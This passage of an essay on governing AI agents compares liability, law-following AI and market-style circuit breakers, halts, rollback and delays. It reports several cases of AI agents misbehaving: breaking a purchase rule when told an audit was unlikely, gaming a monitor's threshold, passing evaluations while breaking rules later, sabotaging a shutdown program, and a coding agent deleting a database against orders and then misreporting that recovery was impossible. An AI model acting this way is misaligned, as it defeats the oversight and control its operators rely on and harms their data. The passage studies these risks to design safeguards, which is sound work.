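A more serious problem is that developers might prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. In the example, a filter that halved the chance of the small accident would save the developer $50 million in expected damages even if the catastrophe stayed just as likely. Fewer small accidents would also mean fewer warnings. Weil accepts this in a reply to a reader. He would make punitive damages depend heavily on how strongly the two risks are correlated, so that a developer saves most by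 preventing accidents whose causes could also lead to a catastrophe. Courts would then need to know those causes, and they would have no small accident to judge if a system behaved perfectly until nobody could stop it.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) responds to three authors who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. He sees liability as the central tool because it makes developers bear the risks they create for others. His proposal has since moved closer to regulation. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would combine strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A duty to buy insurance before release is itself a rule set in advance, and it would also help when developers could not otherwise pay damages.

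### Agents that refuse to break the law

Liability and advance rules change what developers do before release. Once an agent is running, they can prevent a particular act only through safeguards the developer has built into it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose building in a general disposition to obey the law. Their "law-following AI" would do what its user wants but refuse to break important laws, even if ordered to. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys a law only when breaking it would do its user more harm than good.

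A law-following agent refuses acts it recognises as illegal, so the slowness of courts doesn't matter for those acts. Older proposals had programmers translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is now unnecessary because language models can read statutes and court decisions, reason about them with some reliability, and look up changes. They would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights. The incentives would still apply to people and companies, who could be liable for developing, owning, deploying or using a "henchman", an agent willing to break the law for its principal.

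They don't think liability is enough, because illegal acts by an agent may be hard to detect, the cause may be hard to prove, and the company may be unable to pay. For high-stakes uses, above all in government, they would require an agent to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before deployment. They are unsure how far such rules should extend to private companies, but suggest that developers could at least publish which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

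The law is often unsettled. The New York Times's suit against OpenAI is still undecided, so an agent asked to train a model on newspaper articles could only guess whether this was legal. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow some legal risk and have agents consult lawyers in hard cases. A consultation takes hours or days, so an agent that waited for one could no longer act at machine speed, though the delay would be an advantage if the act were irreversible.

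Some harmful acts are also legal. The OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare portal broke no current Australian law, so a perfectly law-following agent might have done the same. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the law need not be an agent's only constraint. They prefer obedience to law over a broader set of values as the main goal because legislators have democratic authority and courts can settle disputes about what a law means. But legislators still have to learn of a new kind of harm and pass a law against it, and the pacing problem applies to that as much as ever.

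The proposal depends most on training. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents won't obey the law by default, and recent tests support this. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents tend to put finishing a task ahead of legal limits. Okamoto and colleagues had twelve models choose a supplier for a simulated company whose instructions included an environmental rule on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier that satisfied the rule charged $5,200, while one that didn't charged $2,800. Across the basic conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best.

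When the instructions said only that the law "requires" a certified supplier, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the cheapest illegal purchase would save. Five models still complied every time, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for its smaller Gemma 4. The models that changed their choice acted much like henchmen. Pressure from managers or colleagues also produced many violations.

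Most of the models were open-weight ones that companies can adapt, so the results may not hold for the most capable systems. The researchers also put the rule in the instructions rather than training the models to obey the law in general. Still, the experiment gives deployers reason to doubt that writing a rule into an agent's instructions is enough. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, so an automatic check of that reasoning could flag most violations before the purchase went through.

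A licensing test would have to be much better than current ones. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither standard benchmarks nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply. Lichkovski and Ibrahim (2025) test compliance more directly in *EU-Agent-Bench*. They give agents harmless requests that the agents can carry out legally or illegally, then check the agents' actions against EU law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends varying the test conditions to find out whether a result reflects the system or only the test, and letting outsiders run their own tests.

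Even so, Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of systems that appear to obey the law during an evaluation and break it once supervision weakens. A regulator who licensed agents by their evaluation scores would approve such a system, and its developer could then cite the licence in court.

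## Automatic halts and deliberate delays

Liability and advance rules can make a developer more careful before release, but they can't stop an agent that is already running. An automatic halt can, because a program triggers it without waiting for anyone to decide. A deliberate delay slows the agent down instead. Both give reason to doubt premise 2 of the speed objection, that AI systems can do much harm before institutions correct them. Stock exchanges have used both for years, so there is evidence about when they work.

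### Halting a falling market

A circuit breaker halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. US stock exchanges first adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, according to the SEC, about a year after the crash of October 1987. The present version compares the S&P 500 with its close on the previous day. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the thresholds:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
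|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Until February 2013, according to the SEC, the market-wide breakers halted trading when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 10%, 20% or 30%. The Dow fell about 9% in the flash crash of May 2010, so the breakers were not triggered. The present rules would have halted trading that day, because the S&P 500 fell by more than 7%.

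TD Ameritrade (2020) reports that the exchanges had used these halts only once before 2020, in October 1997. They used them on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The exchanges set up a working group, which concluded that the four March halts had worked as intended. However, the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

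Since 2013, exchanges have also used price bands, which stop a company's shares from trading too far from their recent price. The band usually extends 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes for large companies, and 10% for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, they can trade only between $95 and $105. When the best offers reach the edge of the band and stay there for 15 seconds, trading in those shares pauses for five minutes and restarts with an auction. Moise (2023) explains that the 15-second wait allows time for momentary shortages of buyers or sellers to end, as they usually do without help. The five-minute pause lets the price move if the company's value has changed.

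Trading pauses have had mixed effects. In Tokyo, they have made prices steadier afterwards. On Nasdaq, they have helped traders find the right price during the pause, but trading was more volatile afterwards than it was after similar price moves without a pause. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* (Gozluklu, 2016) also found that when one share was halted, trading volume and volatility spread to related shares that were still trading.

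### Limits and delays for single orders

A circuit breaker reacts to the combined effect of everyone's orders, while a pre-trade limit checks each order before it reaches the exchange. The SEC's market access rule, which Knight Capital broke, requires a broker's systems to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset financial limit. The systems must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones. The SEC lets each broker choose suitable thresholds.

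How well an automatic limit works depends on the threshold someone chose. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let the other $189 billion through to a program that sold shares in portions. The trader cancelled the order after the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The controls and the gradual selling prevented a far larger loss, but a sensible limit would have blocked the whole order.

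Other measures slow trading down. IEX, a US stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending them through 38 miles of coiled cable. This gives IEX time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before faster traders can take advantage of the old prices. The delay is too short for people to act, since a human reaction takes nearly 3,000 times as long.

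Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed a more thorough change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Exchanges normally handle orders one at a time as they arrive, so a trader who is a microsecond faster than a rival gets the trade. Traders were spending heavily on speed just to beat one another. When the economists compared the E-mini with a fund that follows the same index, they found that the typical price gap between the two lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only seven in 2011, but the profit from each gap had hardly changed.

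Under the batch auction proposal, the exchange would collect orders for an interval such as a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A trader who is 100 microseconds faster than a rival would benefit only if news arrived in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, or one time in 1,000. Traders would then have to compete on price. The Taiwan Stock Exchange used batch auctions for years, which shows that they can work on a large scale, but it switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

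Batch auctions would also limit how often programs can react to one another. At ten auctions a second, there would have been only 140 in the 14 seconds when high-frequency traders passed 27,000 contracts around in May 2010. But nobody can supervise auctions at that rate. Both devices reduce one machine's advantage over another, whereas the speed objection is about machines' advantage over people. A delay reduces that advantage only if it lasts long enough for somebody to understand what is happening.

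### The morning of 24 August 2015

The new halts were tested hardest on Monday, 24 August 2015, after Asian markets fell sharply. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) is the official study, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces its summary. Between 9:30 and 9:45, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10% below their previous close.

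Financial Advisor reports that price bands caused 1,278 five-minute trading pauses that day, compared with fewer than ten on a usual day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are funds whose shares trade on an exchange and should follow the value of the fund's holdings. The 327 products averaged more than three pauses each, while about 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

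The trading pauses on August 24, 2015 seem to have kept some prices from recovering. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning, so traders could not easily tell what a fund's holdings were worth. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* traces the pauses to a jump in trading volume combined with a shortage of traders willing to take the other side. According to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, the head of one brokerage said the firms that normally quote prices often stayed out of the auctions after a pause, which kept the cycle of pauses going. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports a complaint that a five-minute pause was too short for the underlying markets to settle, so some funds paused again almost at once. ICI, which represents fund companies, says some halts came within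 a minute of a security's opening or reopening.

The market-wide breaker failed in the opposite way, by not triggering. A large fund that follows the S&P 500 fell 7.8%, past the 7% threshold, but the official index showed a drop of only 5.2%. The index used each share's latest price from the exchange where the company had its main listing. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, and the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. The breaker's program presumably worked correctly but relied on an out-of-date index value.

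The price bands had a similar weakness. At the opening, exchanges could centre a band on the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. Suppose a fund is worth $50, but the best offer to buy is $30 and the best offer to sell is $50. The midpoint is $40, so a 10% band allows trades only between $36 and $44, which excludes the correct price. ThinkAdvisor's *How Exchange Rules Can Ease Turbulent Markets* (2017) reports that exchanges later switched to the previous day's closing price and improved their opening procedures. Exchanges could fix their rules after the failure because the bad morning cost some investors money but left the market intact.

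### Rushing to beat the halt

The prospect of a halt can also change what people do. An investor who plans to sell during the afternoon may sell at once if the market approaches a threshold, for fear of having to wait. If many people do this, they push prices to the threshold and cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Subrahmanyam worked out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994).

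China's first market-wide circuit breakers took effect in January 2016. They halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Three days after they took effect, a 5% fall halted trading, and the market fell to the 7% threshold within about two minutes of reopening. The authorities suspended the breakers that evening. Because the thresholds were so close together, investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, before a second halt. The gap between the first two US thresholds is three times as wide, and none of the four US halts in March 2020 was followed by a second on the same day.

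US evidence on price bands is less clear. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of the Impact of Straddle States on Options Market Quality* (2016) looked at options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Options became harder to trade in the minutes before the share reached its band, but they became about equally hard to trade when the share came close to the band without reaching it. Traders may have been expecting a halt or just reacting to a large price move. The study also measured how easily people could trade options, which is only indirect evidence about whether they rushed to sell shares.

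An AI agent could respond to a threshold in the same way. If it can predict that a monitor will stop it after 100 file deletions, and it has a reason to finish the job, it may delete the most important files first or stop at 99.

### Halts for trading agents

Financial regulators have begun to ask whether AI agents need their own circuit breakers. In *Agents of change*, a June speech as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden (2026) said that human approval of every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". She said that, for now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, also expects agents to stay in supervised and limited roles in the near term. But Breeden warned that this could change quickly, and that agents responding to the same events in the same way could make a crisis worse.

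The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In Project Logos, they observe agents built on language models in a simulated market to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden said the work could also explore whether regulators need a way to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models cause a crash. She did not announce any results or a decision to introduce such a measure.

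The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that a member of a panel that advises the Bank suggested kill switches to immediately stop agents that influence the behaviour of many customers. The panel also thought regulators should ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain agents, not only whether each firm can use them safely.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. The researchers gave three language models a fake headline about a company whose shares the models held, and all three sold everything. The models did the same when given the text of a fake press release that cut the technology company Emulex's value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. The researchers then simulated a market with 400 agents that made decisions the same way, and a single fake headline caused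 a crash in every run.

The five-minute pause that US exchanges use did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. The agents all sold within one decision cycle, so the price probably didn't stay at the edge of its band for the required 15 seconds. Two other safeguards prevented the crashes. One froze orders automatically without waiting for the language model to respond, and the other enforced a loss limit from outside the model. In a separate test without fake news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. The same safeguards removed this effect.

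These results come from a simulation with copies of the same few models, so they probably exaggerate how closely traders in a real market would agree. They still show that a breaker designed for one kind of crash can miss another. Few agents seem to have the safeguards that worked. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents, and none described a way to stop trading without going through the language model. They also cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

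### What exists and what is still a design

Outside finance, most proposals for stopping agents automatically have not been implemented. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose an untested system that includes a gateway between a company's agents and its computers. The gateway would take less than a tenth of a second to permit, change or block each action, or pass it to a person.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes tiered controls for financial firms. Software running beside each model would act within milliseconds, with the firm's own controls above it. Regulators would run agents that look for dangerous patterns across many firms, and independent auditors would check the whole system. Agents would have less freedom when the risk was higher, so the system could require human approval in a crisis without stopping everything. The paper illustrates the design with a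 case of spoofing by trading agents.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes making legal authority machine-readable. Each agent would appear in a register that links it to a legally responsible person or company. A program would check every action against the contracts and laws that apply to the agent at that moment, and revoking the agent's authority would take effect immediately. Unlike the law-following AI of O'Keefe and colleagues, this system checks actions outside the model, so it doesn't rely on the model to obey the law. But somebody still has to translate vague legal duties into a form a program can apply, and the paper says it is an open question whether the system works.

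Products that can isolate an agent already exist. Blycha and colleagues mention a platform that the chip maker NVIDIA launched in September 2026. It confines each agent to a restricted part of the computer and can cut off one that tries to leave, using hardware that the agent doesn't run on. Rollback, which means restoring a system to an earlier state, exists at least as a prototype. Patil and colleagues built *GoEX* (2024), which can undo some of an agent's actions and restricts what the agent may do where undoing is impossible.

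| Device | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Market-wide breakers and price bands | In use, with experience from real crises |
| Isolating an agent from separate hardware | On sale since September 2026 |
| Rollback of agents' actions | Prototype |
| Automatic order freezes and loss limits for trading agents | Tested in a simulated market by Wang and Saxena |
| Market-wide halt for AI trading | Under study, according to Breeden |
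| Tiered controls with regulators' own agents | Design by Kurshan and colleagues |
| Gateway that checks every action | Design by Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi |
| Machine-readable legal authority | Design by Blycha and colleagues |

### What a halt needs

A halt requires a quantity to measure, a threshold set in advance and a safe state to stop in. A stock market usually has all three. Prices are public, exchanges have decades of data for choosing thresholds, and investors still own their shares while trading is stopped. Even there, the index was misleading in August 2015.

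The easiest things to measure about an AI agent, such as how many actions it takes, how much money it spends or how many files it deletes, are often the least informative. Counting them would catch a runaway system like Knight Capital's router, but it could easily have missed the agents at Hugging Face, which together took only two or three actions a minute. The problem there was whose computers the agents were using, which a monitor can detect only by taking an action's context into account.

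A monitor that judges context makes mistakes, so its threshold is harder to choose. In the earlier example, 1,000 copies took 60,000 actions an hour. If a monitor wrongly raised the alarm for one harmless action in 10,000, it would stop the copies six times an hour. The company would soon raise the threshold, or its staff would start to ignore the alarms.

Missed faults matter more than the speed of the halt. In the same example, the copies caused an average of 4.3 irreversible harms in three days. Suppose an automatic halt catches nine out of ten faults within a second, and staff discover the others after three days. The average falls to 0.43 harms per fault, nearly all from the faults the halt missed. Making the halt ten times faster would barely change this average, but catching 99 faults out of 100 would reduce it to 0.04.

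Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. If an agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, doctors may be unable to use either the old system or the new one. The faulty CrowdStrike update caused damage by stopping computers. A halt is therefore safer if something else can take over the work. Breeden asks whether banks need systems that would let one bank perform another's basic functions during a disruption, as a Ukrainian programme has done since 2022.

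Someone must also have the power to stop every system involved. An exchange can halt all trading on its own systems, and US exchanges have agreed to halt together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this power disappears as agents spread beyond a single company. A company can stop all the agents it runs itself. If several companies' agents share a platform, the companies have to agree on rules for stopping them. The open internet has no central authority, and no single company can apply the most useful controls there. Governments don't fill this gap at present. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the occasional checks under the EU's AI Act don't equip regulators to intervene in what agents do.

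### Acts that nobody can take back

A kill switch only prevents an agent's future actions, so it can't make published medical records private again. Copies of the agent may also be running on other people's servers, which the developer can't switch off. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report by Anthropic, which says that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

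The agent may also interfere with the switch. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that a program would shut them down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the program, in up to 97% of runs in certain versions of the test. They may only have been trying to finish the tasks, so this doesn't show that they wanted to survive. The sabotage is still a good reason to put the switch on separate hardware, where the agent can't reach it.

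Rollback can repair damage that a kill switch comes too late to prevent, but only inside systems that keep a record of their earlier state. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The rollback would have failed if the agent had also deleted the saved copies, and it could not have recalled an email or a payment to another bank.

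For acts like these, a delay beforehand is more useful than a halt afterward. Since October 2024, UK law has allowed banks to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have good reason to suspect fraud. A forced wait also gave Ethereum's users time to recover the money taken from The DAO. A company could impose a similar wait on agents, but only for acts that seem irreversible. If 1% of the 60,000 actions an hour seemed irreversible and each took a reviewer ten minutes, the company would need 100 reviewers working at any moment, or ten if the share were 0.1%.

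This depends on recognising the dangerous 1%, but an irreversible act can look routine. An agent might shorten how long a company keeps its backups, then delete some old files a month later. Each step would probably pass a check, but together they could destroy the only copy of those files. Rules for single actions will miss some of these combinations, just as pre-trade limits can miss a crash made up of individually reasonable orders.

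### After the halt

Halting an agent doesn't change its weights, so it restarts with the same values. After the five-second trading pause in May 2010, buyers returned, but the fund's program kept selling. An agent with a bad aim would behave more like that program than like the buyers. When OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026, its agents soon reached the internet again.

A halt can still help change a model's values indirectly, because it preserves evidence and gives developers time to find the cause. They could then retrain the model, although this might only teach it to avoid whatever triggered the halt. Traders need only minutes to find a fair price for a share, but developers may need months to find and remove a fault in a model's values, if they can do it at all. The halt would have to last until the fault was removed, and a company that loses revenue every day its model is switched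 off has a strong reason to restart it sooner.
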